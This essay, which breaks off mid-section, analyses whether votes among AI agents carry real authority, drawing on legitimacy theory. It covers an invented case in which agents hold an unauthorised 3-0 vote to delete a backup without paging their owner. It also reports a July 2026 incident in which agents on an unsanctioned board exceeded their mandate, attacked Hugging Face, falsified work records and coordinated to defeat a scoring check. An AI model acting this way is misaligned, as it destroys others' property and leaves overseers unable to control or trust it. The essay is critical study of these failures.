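# How groups of AI agents give their own decisions the appearance of authority

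## What it means for AI agents to decide something together without a mandate

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a web browser or a payment system. Companies now often run several agents at once, and a group has to settle questions that a lone agent does not, such as who does which part of the work, whose version stands when two conflict, and whether to take a step that could do damage. Groups of agents sometimes settle these questions the way committees and firms do. They vote, hold vetoes, appoint leads, or let a proposal pass unless someone objects within ten minutes, and a log then records the step as "approved".

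A group of AI agents is sometimes right to say it "decided" something, because a person entitled to decide set up the vote beforehand and agreed to accept the outcome. In other cases, the agents only agreed with one another, and nobody with the right to decide knew about it. The logs can look identical in both cases, so anyone who has to answer for the step afterwards (the owner of the system, an auditor, a customer who lost data) needs a way to tell them apart.

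### How agents run, singly and in groups

Anthropic's policy note *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent's work as a loop in which the agent plans, acts, looks at the result, adjusts, and repeats until the task is done or it needs a person's input. In the note's example, an agent handles a batch of receipts from a business trip. It transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and the vendor, picks a category and submits the claim. If the expense system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may stop and ask whether it should fetch the company's expense policy before trying again. Because the agent files the receipts itself, rather than only answering questions about them as a chatbot would, it can file them wrongly.

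An agent's model runs with a harness (the instructions and guardrails it runs under), tools, and an environment that determines which files and systems the agent can reach. Any of these three can limit what the agent may do. For example, the harness might require confirmation before every submission, or the environment might not contain the payroll folder.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) contrasts hierarchies, where a coordinating agent divides a task among subagents, with networks of agents that have equal standing. The agents communicate by sending messages or by reading and writing the same files. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a shared workspace called a blackboard, where agents post partial solutions and others add to them when they can. An agent's role, such as tester or security reviewer, is often only a line or two in its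 instructions.

*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) cites a run in which, according to the developer OpenAI, roughly 10,000 agents exchanged 2.7 million messages over 88 hours while producing a proof about the equations of fluid flow. No person can approve each step of a group that sends more than eight messages a second, so most of its internal decisions have to come from some procedure that the agents run themselves.

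Why the procedures look so human is a matter of interpretation. *The Hermon Moment* (2026) argues that models learned words such as "veto", "owner" and "authority" from human text during training and use them with other agents. No experiment backs this, but it fits how developers build the models. It also means that an agent can write "veto" in a shared file when nobody has given it the power to veto anything.

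### Who may permit what

A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. A mandate is permission for a kind of action, from a principal entitled to give it. An authorisation is the approval that lets one action go ahead under a mandate. For example, a finance director gives an agent a mandate when she tells it to pay office suppliers up to 500 dollars each. She gives an authorisation when she clicks "confirm" beside one invoice.

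*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), which proposes tying agents to accountable owners, illustrates the limits of a mandate with an example in which Alice lets her agent trade up to 50,000 dollars between two stated times. After that the permission lapses, but Alice still owns the agent and is answerable for it. If the agent trades an hour late, it has no mandate, even if the trade is a good one.

An authorisation can cover a single kind of action or a whole plan. Anthropic lets users mark each action as always allowed, needing approval or blocked, so that an agent may read a calendar freely but must ask before it sends an invitation. People tend to stop reading these requests when a task produces dozens of them. The company's programming tool therefore also lets a user review and approve a whole plan before the work starts. One approval then covers many actions, and whether it also covers a step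 that was not in the plan is open to interpretation.

Delegation means passing on part of one's own authority, so the recipient cannot receive more than the giver held. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, applies this limit to businesses that build products on Claude. Such a business can raise its users' permissions to its own level but no higher. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) extends the idea to chains, in which a person delegates to an agent that passes part of that authority to another agent. The person can attach conditions, limit the length of the chain, or require several people to approve the grant.

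According to the same work, designers find it easier to restrict which resources an agent can reach than to restrict everything it might do. An agent's account may therefore be able to delete a folder that no one told the agent it could delete, so access is poor evidence of what anyone permitted.

Askell and colleagues use "principal" more widely, for anyone whose instructions the model should give weight to, so a coordinating agent counts as a principal for its subagents. But the coordinator should treat what the subagents send back as information, not as instructions. Under this rule, a coordinator that polls three subagents and gets three yeses has received three reports but no new permission. Whether models follow the rule in a long-running group is an empirical question that a statement of intentions cannot settle.

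### Being believed, having standing, being lawful

A decision has perceived legitimacy when agents or people believe it ought to be followed. It has normative legitimacy when it actually has the standing to bind others, whatever anyone believes. Its legality depends on whether the law allows it or gives it force. In ordinary life the three usually occur together, so people treat them as the same thing.

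People can be wrong about whether a decision has authority. Suppose a man in a reflective vest stands at the gate of a field beside a concert and collects ten dollars a car. The drivers pay because he looks like an attendant, but he has no connection with the owner of the field and no authority to charge them. Or suppose a cycling club elects a new treasurer on Tuesday, and on Wednesday she freezes spending. Members who missed the meeting ignore her and keep sending their claims to her predecessor. Her decision binds them even though they don't think so. In a third case, an aunt tells her family that her niece is to inherit her piano. They all accept her choice, but she never changes her will, and in many legal systems a spoken wish of that kind has no force.

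Writers on AI agents use "legitimacy" in both of the non-legal senses. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) derives the legitimacy of institutions from trust that the system is just. Its example is a police agent whose authority to make an arrest is meaningless because the agent cannot communicate it to other agents. That seems right about whether the arrest will succeed, but it would also imply that the club's treasurer had no authority until the absent members heard about the election, which seems wrong. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) uses the normative sense, arguing that humans must keep authority over a group's purposes and constraints and must themselves be accountable to the people affected. Theories differ over what gives a decision its standing, but on any theory that separates standing from belief, every agent in a group can follow a decision that has none.

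### Commissioned, improvised and overriding procedures

A procedure is *commissioned* when people told the agents to use it and accepted the result in advance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* treats voting as an ordinary component, for which a designer can choose a simple majority, votes weighted by confidence or past accuracy, or a quorum. In *Voting Protocols as Coordination Mechanisms for Role-Constrained Multi-Agent Tutoring Systems* (2026), agents with different teaching roles voted on how to respond to a student. Changing the voting rule while keeping roles and student tasks fixed changed how the group reached its decision. Under every rule, the winning proposal changed after deliberation 56 to 70 per cent of the time.

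Designers can give AI agents a great deal of power to decide. *QOC DAO* (2025) plans an organisation whose rules run as software. In its last stage, AI agents stand in for the groups that a proposal affects, and their combined evaluation is the final decision, with no human review. The people who adopt the scheme give the agents this power, so far as it is theirs to give, though one may well think it reckless to do so.

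A procedure is *improvised* when agents invent it to carry out a task that someone assigned. Suppose four agents are assigned to translate a manual. They agree that whichever agent writes its name at the top of a chapter keeps that chapter until it is finished, and they settle disputed terms by majority vote. Nobody asked for these rules or would object to them. A quick check is to ask whether a single agent with the same instructions could have done what the group did. If so, the vote only chose among options the agents were already allowed to take.

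A joint decision becomes a problem when its effects extend beyond the task. The translators might vote to buy a licence for a terminology database, or their note that "every chapter needs sign-off from the terminology lead" might still be in the shared folder when different agents begin next month's job. Sunehag argues that shared notes and role assignments can carry unassigned commitments into later work. He proposes that agents work freely within an approved mandate and refer any commitment beyond it to the user.

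A procedure is *overriding* when it replaces or defeats the agents' instructions. Suppose the translators' client wants a human reviewer to see the text before publication, but the agents vote that review is unnecessary and publish. A real instance occurred on the message board of July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI's agents used the board to coordinate work outside their assigned tasks through norms such as HOLD, VETO and "owner".

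A group of agents can overrule someone without any single agent intending to. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, warned that groups could develop goals that cannot be ascribed to any member. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, adds a related safety concern that a group may not accept correction even if each of its agents does. An investigator who reads each agent's instructions separately may therefore find nothing wrong.

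Only improvised and overriding procedures lack a mandate from the start, and improvised ones are often harmless. Commissioned procedures begin with a mandate, but agents can exceed it. For example, if a company tells its agents to vote on the wording of an advertisement and they also vote on its budget, they are using the procedure the company asked for to make a decision it did not ask them to make.

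### An invented case: the deleted backup

Joan Tully runs payments at a small online shop. On Friday evening she writes to three agents: "Keep the payment service running over the weekend. You can restart processes, clear temporary files and move old logs. Page me if you're stuck." She does not mention backups. One agent coordinates, and the other two look after storage and the database. On Saturday the coordinator writes a work plan in a shared file that Tully has never seen. It gives the plan the heading "operations council" and names the three agents as members.

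At 2:10 on Sunday morning the disk is 97 per cent full. The agents have already cleared the temporary files and moved the logs. At the rate the disk is filling, the service will stop taking payments at about five. The coordinator proposes deleting a 400-gigabyte backup from fourteen months ago and calls a vote.

| Agent | What it had read | What it had not read or checked | Vote and stated reason |
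|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Tully's message in full; the disk figures | What the backup contained; whether another copy existed | Yes: "service at risk" |
| Storage agent | The coordinator's summary, "keep the service up, free space as needed"; records showing that no program had opened the backup for eleven months | Tully's own message; whether another copy existed | Yes: "unused" |
| Database agent | The same summary; a finance team note in the shared folder, "keep the pre-migration backup until the audit is done" | Tully's own message; whether this was the backup in the note; whether the audit was over | Yes: "agree with the others" |

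The database agent does not pass the finance note on to the other two agents. At 2:14 the storage agent, whose account can delete anything on the disk, permanently deletes the backup. The log entry reads: "Old backup deleted to free space. Approved by the operations council, 3–0." None of the agents pages Tully, whose phone is on. The service runs without interruption, and she reads the log on Monday.

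Her message neither lists backups among the things the agents may touch nor puts them off limits. Depending on how one reads "keep the payment service running", the vote was either an improvised way of doing the job or a substitute for the page she had asked for. The deletion was also irreversible. Tomašev and colleagues give deleting a database as an example of a task that needs stricter limits than drafting an email. Irreversibility makes it more important to know whose decision this was, but does not settle the question.

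### The questions to answer, in order

Tully could start by asking whether the three votes were well informed. That would be early, since even a well-informed vote may have been about something the agents had no permission to decide. A workable order is this:

1. By what standard would the decision count as legitimate, and in whose eyes: Tully's, the finance team's, the customers'?
2. What happened? Which agent proposed the deletion, what did each one know when it voted, and where did the "operations council" come from?
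3. Which person, if any, permitted this kind of action? Was the permission that person's to give, and did it still hold on Sunday morning?
4. Did the second and third votes add any evidence to the first?
5. Did the titles and the division of work change what the agents checked, or leave a problem for somebody else to raise?
6. If the agents followed rules of their own making, who could have changed those rules or appealed against them?
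7. Would the people who read "approved by the operations council, 3–0" have accepted the same deletion from one agent acting alone?
8. What limit, set on Friday, would have put the question to Tully before the backup was gone?

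## Choosing a standard of legitimacy

Whether the operations council's 3–0 vote had any authority depends on what makes a decision binding, and scholars have disagreed about that for a century. Sociologists mostly ask why people go along with a decision, while philosophers ask when they ought to. People can go along with an agent council's decision even when they have no good reason to, so an investigator's choice of standard can change the conclusion.

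### Why people go along with a decision

In *Economy and Society*, published posthumously in 1922, Max Weber argued that people obey commands without supervision because they believe the person giving the command has a right to give it. The belief may rest on custom, on devotion to a remarkable leader, or on law. Weber called authority based on law "legal-rational" and thought it typical of modern offices. People obey the rules that created the office, regardless of who holds it. The office has a limited area of competence, so a tax inspector can demand your receipts but can't tell you where to park. It also has a superior who hears complaints, and it keeps written files.

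Joan Tully's agents had a written file, named members and a recorded vote, but no rule had created their council or given it authority over anything. Weber's theory predicts that this won't affect obedience as long as everyone believes the council has the right to decide. Weber was describing what people believe, so he offered no standard for judging whether those beliefs were mistaken.

Language models seem poor at checking competence. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models play a company's purchasing assistant. The models' instructions included a state regulation requiring certified suppliers for larger purchases, and certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much as the others. When the regulation was a plain command with no mention of fines, eleven of the twelve models chose a certified supplier at least 96 per cent of the time. Compliance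 fell sharply when managers made demands or gave permission for an exception, although a manager has no power to waive state law. Okamoto and colleagues also set out to test whether models obey rules from legitimate sources, but they did this by varying the regulation's wording, from a command to a neutral statement, without changing its source. The result is therefore evidence of how models react to a commanding tone, but little evidence of whether a rule's source affects their compliance.

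Organisation theorists adopted Weber's focus on belief and asked what that belief rests on. In *Managing Legitimacy*, Suchman (1995) called legitimacy pragmatic when an audience accepts something because it serves their interests, moral when they think it is right, and cognitive when it is so familiar that they take it for granted. Tully might accept the deletion because payments kept going through, or because she thinks a vote by three reviewers is a proper way to decide. Or she might never think to question the log, because "approved by the operations council, 3–0" looks like every other approval she has read.

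Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues (2016), in *Organizational Legitimacy*, distinguish organisations that people accept without thinking from those they have examined and found proper. In their example, shoppers take an old food company for granted while government inspectors keep checking it. They consider the company's standing more secure with the shoppers, because shoppers aren't looking for faults. If the same is true of agents, the approvals that nobody examines would be the ones that last, which is worrying.

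John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977, in *Institutionalized Organizations*, that firms often adopt departments, job titles and evaluation procedures because society regards them as proper, whether or not they help with the work. In a passage that Deephouse and colleagues quote, they wrote that such a structure "protects the organization from having its conduct questioned". They added that the official structure and the daily work tend to diverge, and that people avoid close inspection because it would expose the gap. A council of agents that fits their theory would accumulate titles and sign-offs with little effect on what anyone checks. One can test for this by rerunning the task without the council and seeing whether the decisions change. The theory may not fully apply to agents, though, because Meyer and Rowan's firms needed money and customers from outside, whereas agents might copy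 official titles and procedures from their training text even with nobody to impress.

Andrew Rehfeld applied a similar idea to representation in *Towards a General Theory of Political Representation* (2006). On his account, someone represents a group when a relevant audience recognises them as its representative, by whatever rules of recognition that audience uses. The United Nations can recognise a dictator's ambassador as speaking for a country whose people chose neither the dictator nor the ambassador. If Tully's database agent had signed its vote "for the finance team" and the other two agents had accepted that, it would have acted as finance's representative within the council, although nobody in finance had heard of it. Rehfeld separated whether someone represents a group from whether they do so legitimately. He also held that the relevant audience depends on what the representative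 is there to do, so two other agents are the wrong audience if the job is to release finance's hold on a backup.

### What a decision needs besides belief

David Beetham argued against Weber in *The Legitimation of Power* (1991) that if legitimacy were only belief, good propaganda would be enough to create it. He proposed three tests. The powerful must have acquired and used their power according to established rules. Those rules must be justifiable by beliefs that the powerful and their subordinates share. And the subordinates must have done something that expresses consent, such as voting or signing a contract.

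The council does badly on all three tests. The only established rule was Tully's message, which didn't provide for a council. A rule that "a majority of agents may delete company data" would need a justification that she and the finance team could accept, and nobody had offered them one. Neither she nor the finance team had done anything to express consent. Tully's silence after reading the log on Monday wouldn't count, since by then she had nothing left to refuse. Beetham expected power that fails his tests to be fragile under strain, so a council like this one might run smoothly for months and then lose all support at the first expensive mistake.

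Writing about the European Union in *Governing in Europe* (1999), Fritz Scharpf distinguished between input legitimacy, which democratic decisions gain by reflecting what the people want, and output legitimacy, which they gain by solving the people's problems. Vivien Schmidt added "throughput" legitimacy in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013). It depends on the quality of the decision-making process, such as whether it is open, accountable and accessible to outside interests. She argued that a good process can't make up for missing input or poor output, but a bad one can discredit both.

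Tully's case had some output legitimacy, since the shop kept taking payments, though the finance team may still suffer for it. Its throughput legitimacy was poor, because the storage agent voted on a summary and the database agent didn't share the finance note. Even if the agents had shared everything and kept perfect minutes, the council would still have lacked input legitimacy on Schmidt's account, because nobody asked Tully or the finance team what they wanted. Agents are good at producing minutes, so people reading their logs can easily mistake a well-documented process for one that consulted the people affected.

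Joseph Raz's theory, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), is the most favourable to agents. Raz thought that authority is a service. One party has authority over another if the second would follow the reasons that already apply to them better by obeying than by deciding alone. For example, a hiker who wants to get home alive might hire a mountain guide who judges avalanche slopes better than she does. When he says not to cross a slope, she should treat his answer as settling the matter and not as one more opinion to weigh. His authority covers only decisions about the route.

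By this standard, a council can have real authority over its own members. The translating agents' rule about who keeps a chapter is an example, because each agent does its task better by obeying the rule than by judging for itself each time. The council could even have some authority over Tully about which processes to restart, but not about whether the company still needed an old backup, because the finance team knew more about that.

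### The same rule, voted in or imposed

There is good evidence that voting on a rule can change how people behave under it. Studies found, for instance, that farmers break fewer irrigation rules when they wrote the rules themselves. But groups that choose a rule may be more cooperative to begin with. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, later designed an experiment to separate the effect of voting from this difference between groups.

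The experiment divided 276 students at Brown University into groups of four. For ten rounds, each student played a game with a random partner from the group. If both cooperated, they earned 50 points each, and if both defected, 40 each. If only one defected, the defector earned 60 and the other player 10. A player who cares only about points therefore does better by defecting, whatever the partner does. By the tenth round, cooperation had fallen to 7 per cent.

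The students then voted on a fine for anyone who defected against a cooperating partner, which would cut the defector's 60 points to 48. With the fine, cooperating earns more points than defecting if the partner cooperates (50 against 48) but fewer if the partner defects (10 against 40). A player who cares only about points should cooperate only when at least about 94 per cent sure that the partner will.

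After the vote, a computer randomly chose whether to count a group's votes or to ignore them and decide at random whether to impose the fine. The students learned which had happened. The researchers could then compare students who had voted the same way and faced the same fine, some because of the group's vote and some by chance. The table gives the share who cooperated in the first round under the fine.

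| How the student had voted | Fine came from the group's vote | Computer imposed the fine |
|---|---|---|
| For the fine | 82% | 58% |
| Against the fine | 41% | 42% |

The vote raised cooperation by 24 points among supporters of the fine. It had no effect on opponents at first, but they too cooperated more for a few later rounds, partly because they kept meeting supporters who cooperated. Averaged over the group, the fine raised cooperation by 36 points when the computer imposed it and by 50 when the group chose it.

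Players may cooperate more after a successful vote simply because they learn from it that their partners favour cooperation. To check this, the researchers ran new sessions with 148 students and told some groups that at least two members had voted for the fine before the computer imposed it. Supporters in those groups cooperated 62.5 per cent of the time, still well below 82 per cent. The effect is less certain for whole groups. Among groups that had split two against two, cooperation averaged 52 per cent under a chosen fine and 44 per cent under an imposed one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

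A later re-analysis, *The Democracy Effect*, confirmed the result in the 2010 data but found no effect in a second experiment, where people worked at a task and their pay did not depend on anyone else's effort. Perhaps voting helps mainly when people need to predict one another. The original experiment measured whether people complied with a rule, and higher compliance doesn't prove that they were obliged to comply. The experimenters also gave the vote a mandate from the start by setting it up and telling everyone how it worked.

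### The nearest tests with language models

A matching test with language models would give every group of agents the same rule, let some groups vote it in, impose it on the others, and tell each group which had happened. No such test has turned up. Several experiments come close, but each varies something else along with whether the agents voted.

In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) had groups of six agents play a game about contributing to a shared pool, either under rules they voted on as they played or under imposed rules that an automated search had found beforehand. On a scale that combined productivity, survival and harm, groups under the imposed rules scored 0.472 and groups under their own rules scored 0.376. The researchers then changed the game so that every contribution destroyed value. The imposed rules still required agents to contribute everything, and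 groups under them scored 0.477, while groups under their own rules scored 0.536.

The rules differed in content as well as origin, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of voting. The imposed rules required agents to spend their own tokens on punishing anyone who withheld contributions. Niranjani and colleagues report that no group of agents proposed a punishment rule for itself in thirty runs. That seems slightly overstated, since their sample of voted rules includes a 5 per cent penalty for low contributions.

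In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), agents shared a resource that would run out if they took too much. Groups that elected a leader every round ended up with 16.7 per cent more in total than groups with a fixed leader. But the average for fixed leaders included groups stuck with a leader whose instructions made it ruthlessly competitive, and these groups collapsed almost at once. With GPT-4o, groups under a fixed leader that cared about the others did best, with 221 units against 179 for groups with elections. The elections probably helped by keeping bad candidates out. Whether agents follow a leader more willingly because they chose it remains unknown.

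Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, found that agents cooperated most under a fixed manager, less under an elected one and least when the job rotated. They ran only five trials of each set-up and reported no measure of variation, so small differences between set-ups are weak evidence. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) let each agent choose between a group that could punish and one that could not, but the agents did not vote.

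### Authority that only people can pass down

Under the strictest standard, a group of agents has exactly the authority that people gave it, and its own procedures cannot add to that. If Tully had no right to destroy the finance team's records, her agents had none either, and a unanimous vote could not create one. One reason to favor this standard is that people who lose records or money because of a decision need somebody who has to explain it, compensate them, or perhaps lose a job over it. An agent can write an explanation, but it has no savings to pay them from and no career to lose.

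This view leaves agents plenty to decide. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes an economy of agents with different owners, in which humans write founding rules that no agent can change. Agents vote on working rules, such as how to divide a job and what deadline to set, and software rejects any that break a founding rule. Each agent's human owner loses money if the agent misbehaves. The scheme relies on most owners being reasonable. Ruan and Zhang planned to test it with up to 1,000 agents but had not yet chosen a language model.

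People don't always get their authority from someone who already had it, which is a problem for the strict answer. After a crash on a country road, a passer-by may start directing traffic, and drivers ought to do as she says even though nobody appointed her. The delegates who met in Philadelphia in 1787 had instructions to revise the Articles of Confederation, but they wrote a new constitution instead. It is also hard to explain how any authority began if it can only pass from one holder to the next.

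Still, neither example gives Tully's agents much support. The passer-by's authority lasts until the police arrive and covers only what the emergency requires. The delegates' text took effect after state conventions had ratified it, so other people supplied the authority the delegates lacked. An agent that halts a runaway process while its owner is out of reach might fairly compare itself to the passer-by. The operations council can't, because it made a permanent deletion with almost three hours to spare, and Tully's phone was on.

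### Procedures that earn authority by their results

Someone persuaded by Raz and by Scharpf's idea of output legitimacy might say that the source of a council's power matters less than how well it decides. The better version of this view judges the procedure in advance, by its record on similar decisions, rather than excusing any decision that turns out well. If a council of agents reliably manages disk space better than Tully would, she serves her own aims by deferring to it, and insisting on her personal approval each time would make the shop worse off for the sake of a formality.

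Agents' own rules sometimes improve results. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents sharing a fishery proposed laws as short computer programs, voted on them, and lived under the ones that passed. When fish were plentiful, self-government raised the share of communities that survived intact by 22.5 percentage points. The advantage disappeared when there were too few fish to keep everyone alive. In Niranjani and colleagues' experiment, the imposed rules likewise went from best to worst when the game changed. Good results in ordinary weeks are therefore weak support for a decision made in an emergency, which is when a council is most tempted to act alone. Whether several votes are more accurate than one is a separate empirical question.

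A deeper objection holds even if the record is excellent. If your neighbour is a better investor than you, she still may not move your savings into her preferred fund, however sure she is of the return. If she does and you profit, you can still complain. Her good judgement is a reason for you to hire her, but it doesn't give her the right to act before you have. Raz allowed for this, since he accepted that on some matters deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. He was also explaining when people should obey orders, and the council gave none. It needed permission because it destroyed something that belonged to someone else.

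### Fair procedure among the people affected

People disagree about which results are good, so an appeal to results often restarts the argument it was meant to end. A fair procedure, in which everyone with something at stake has a say, sees the evidence and can object, gives even the losers a reason to accept the outcome, because it treats everyone's interests as equal. Jürgen Habermas defended a demanding version of this idea in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), where a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in free discussion. On this view, agents that ran a fair procedure could produce legitimate decisions without a chain of permissions from above.

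In Tully's case, the people affected include Tully, the finance team, the auditors, and any customers with records in the backup. None of them voted, and the agents who did had little to lose from the deletion. Deciding who is affected is hard even in ordinary politics. Robert Goodin pointed out in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that who is affected depends on what gets decided, which in turn depends on who takes part. Someone has to choose the participants before the first vote, and if the agents do it themselves, they can leave out whoever would object.

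Fair voting rules also don't guarantee fair treatment. In a simulation in *LLM Economist* (2025), three agents with equal votes elected one of themselves each year to set taxes. Two of them kept electing each other, and the third ended up about 25 per cent worse off than they were. The elections in Seyedin and colleagues' experiment had a different problem. When the manager's job came with a salary, five of the six models they tested offered private deals to win or keep it.

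Agents' consent to their own procedure may not make it legitimate. Consent usually counts because the person giving it understands what they are giving up, could have refused, and has interests that refusing would protect. It is doubtful that an agent meets any of these conditions. A developer can turn an agent's "yes" into a "no" by editing a line of the prompt, and agreement among three copies of one model may be closer to one person agreeing three times than to three people reaching agreement.

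Behaviour that looks like self-interest is hard to interpret. The fishing agents in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* readily drafted laws that would remove members of the group but almost never passed them. Whether such a law passed depended on when the removal would take effect and whether the ballot named who would be removed. If people voted this way, we would assume they were protecting themselves and their friends. Models might be doing something similar, or reproducing how people in stories vote, or reacting to the wording of the ballot. If AI agents have interests, their consent should count on matters that affect them, such as their own removal. But it couldn't replace the finance team's consent to losing its records, just as Tully's neighbours couldn't consent on her behalf.

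The strict answer therefore seems the right default for agents that work for somebody. A good record gives a principal a reason to commission a vote among agents, and the interests of outsiders limit what that principal can hand over. Neither the record nor those interests entitle the agents to go ahead without asking. The table applies these standards to a vote that agents set up for themselves.

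| Element of legitimacy | Can the agents' vote supply it? | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the decision binds (Weber) | Yes, at least among the agents | Nothing, which is why belief is weak evidence of a mandate |
| A familiar form that nobody questions (Suchman; Meyer and Rowan) | Yes, easily | Nothing |
| A settled way to divide assigned work (Raz) | Yes | A task that a principal assigned |
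| Recognition as someone's representative (Rehfeld) | Only in the eyes of the other agents | Recognition by the people who can release what is at stake |
| An open and accountable process (Schmidt) | In part | Full information for each voter, and a way for outsiders to object |
| Good results (Scharpf's output) | Sometimes | A record on the same kind of decision, judged by the people who bear the cost |
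| Conformity with established, justifiable rules (Beetham) | No | A rule that existed before the vote and that those subject to it could accept |
| The wishes of the people affected (Scharpf's input) | No | Asking them |
| Consent of the people affected (Beetham) | No | Their own agreement, while they can still refuse |
| Permission to use or destroy what belongs to others | No | A grant from the owner, or from someone with power to act for the owner |

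## How agents on an unsanctioned message board made rules and obeyed them

If agents' own procedures add nothing to the authority that people gave them, someone judging a real decision has to work out what the agents decided, by what rule, and who could have stopped it. In the best-documented case, from July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents built a working system of owners, assignments, vetoes and signed orders on a message board that nobody at the company had set up. Investigators could read the agents' posts and their reasoning, the running notes that a model writes for itself before it acts.

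### What the agents were doing there

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters, the "flag". OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once and meant each to work alone. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks mentioned on the message board were among those 198.

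On the evening of 8 July, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 got stuck on an impossible task. It found that it could leave messages in a software store that other agents were using, and it posted a request for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting. By the end of 13 July, the agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, and some had falsified parts of their own work records.

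METR traced the agents' motive to how they expected the test to be scored. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct flags. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and inferred that a scorer would check how each agent had obtained its flag. Most of the work organised on the board was an attempt to defeat this check. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include it, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags.

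No person had permitted any of this. The instructions limited each agent to the specified flaw, and agents often noted in their reasoning that they had exceeded that limit. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. It is less clear how they came to treat one another's words as permission anyway.

### Following a message to its effect

Two METR staff and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work. To reconstruct a decision, they tried to find which agent wrote a message, which agents read it, and what each did next. When they checked 100 randomly chosen messages, they found the exact action that produced the message in 93 cases.

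METR could easily have misjudged whether agents obeyed a HOLD if it had looked only at the board. When an hour of quiet followed a HOLD, the other agents may have been obeying it, but they may also have been busy elsewhere or never have read it. An agent's reasoning can help show whether it waited because of the HOLD, though it may not mention everything that led to an action. The transcripts also gave no times for individual actions, so METR had to estimate them. In a test against known times, the median error was about 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours.

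### Owners, assignments and mailboxes

Agents named themselves, often after their tasks. An agent could become the "owner" of a file or piece of work by announcing that it was the owner, or when another agent assigned it the job.

The busiest early coordinator appears in METR's report as PHASEONE[big], because OpenAI redacted part of its name. It arrived about ten hours after the board began, with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger computing budget, so it could run for longer. The founder sent it a file of notes so that it could take over the research. Nobody voted on this, and no rule allowed a founder to name its successor. PHASEONE[big] was polite at first, suggesting that one agent take part of a job while it did another part itself, and writing "please take" to a third agent.

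METR estimates that PHASEONE[big] sent about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share was closer to 20 per cent on 9 July and about 5 per cent by 11 July. These percentages are uncertain because they combine two ways of counting assignments. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on, and of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, 9 had at some point received work that started with PHASEONE[big]. But other agents sent about nine in ten assignments, so PHASEONE[big] was a busy organiser rather than the agent in charge. During the attack on Hugging Face, other agents did most of the coordinating, including JAN183411, which had just made the most important breakthrough.

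None of these agents held an office in Weber's sense, since no rule had created one. They had notes, time or a recent success, and others found it convenient to let them divide up the work. PHASEONE[big] noted "too many duplicate efforts" in its reasoning, and on Raz's account authority solves this sort of problem. But his argument supports only a way of dividing up a job, and nobody had given the agents this job.

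The board's mailboxes show in more detail how a convention caught on. On the evening of 9 July an agent created a personal mailbox and asked for a reply there, but never got one. About five hours later a different agent, 23619E, had the same idea because the board's main list had grown too long. In METR's paraphrase of its reasoning, it knew that this was not the existing convention and thought it might introduce one. A few minutes later it tried to leave a message in a peer's mailbox but found that the peer didn't have one. That peer wrote to 23619E's mailbox about five hours later. Later still, another agent came across a mailbox, copied the idea, and ended up with 124 entries in its own.

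The mailbox spread because it was useful and easy to copy; nobody could require its use. Two agents seem to have invented it separately within hours. This is less surprising than it would be among people, because about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Many of them may therefore have followed the same convention without having agreed on it.

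### HOLD, STOP, VETO and GO

Agents used HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, STOP to end an activity, VETO to block a proposal and GO to release one. Between 7 and 13 July, METR counted 3,810 coordination messages, a category that also includes plans, claims and confirmations. In the same week, agents sent 37,386 messages sharing information or ideas and 19,261 questions and requests. The count is based on how each message opens, so it misses any HOLD that appears later in a message. Still, agents seem to have used the board mainly to share findings and ask for help, and much less to give orders.

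Many agents took these words seriously. One saw others violating a hold and decided to keep respecting it. When JAN183411 asked the "swarm" to hold while it prepared to copy data out of Hugging Face, another agent wrote "Need respect JAN hold" and considered asking permission. OpenAI concludes from this that the group respected the command, although one agent's reasoning is weak evidence of how the group behaved.

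Other holds failed. One agent found that somebody had overwritten shared work despite its HOLD, and decided to restore the work and post a VETO. Another complained on the board that a rival group was blocking its work and had "ignored our pause requests". METR describes no penalty for breaking a hold beyond complaints and attempts to repair the damage, so a HOLD was closer to a request than an order.

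At least one prohibition came out of an accident. An agent urged a peer to try something that might crash the peer's own run. The peer agreed, announced the test, and never reported back. Over the next ten minutes, other agents grew alarmed and told everyone not to repeat the test. Agents were much more careful with such tests afterwards. They could see what had happened to the volunteer, so they didn't need to believe that whoever wrote the warning was in charge.

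### When silence counted as approval

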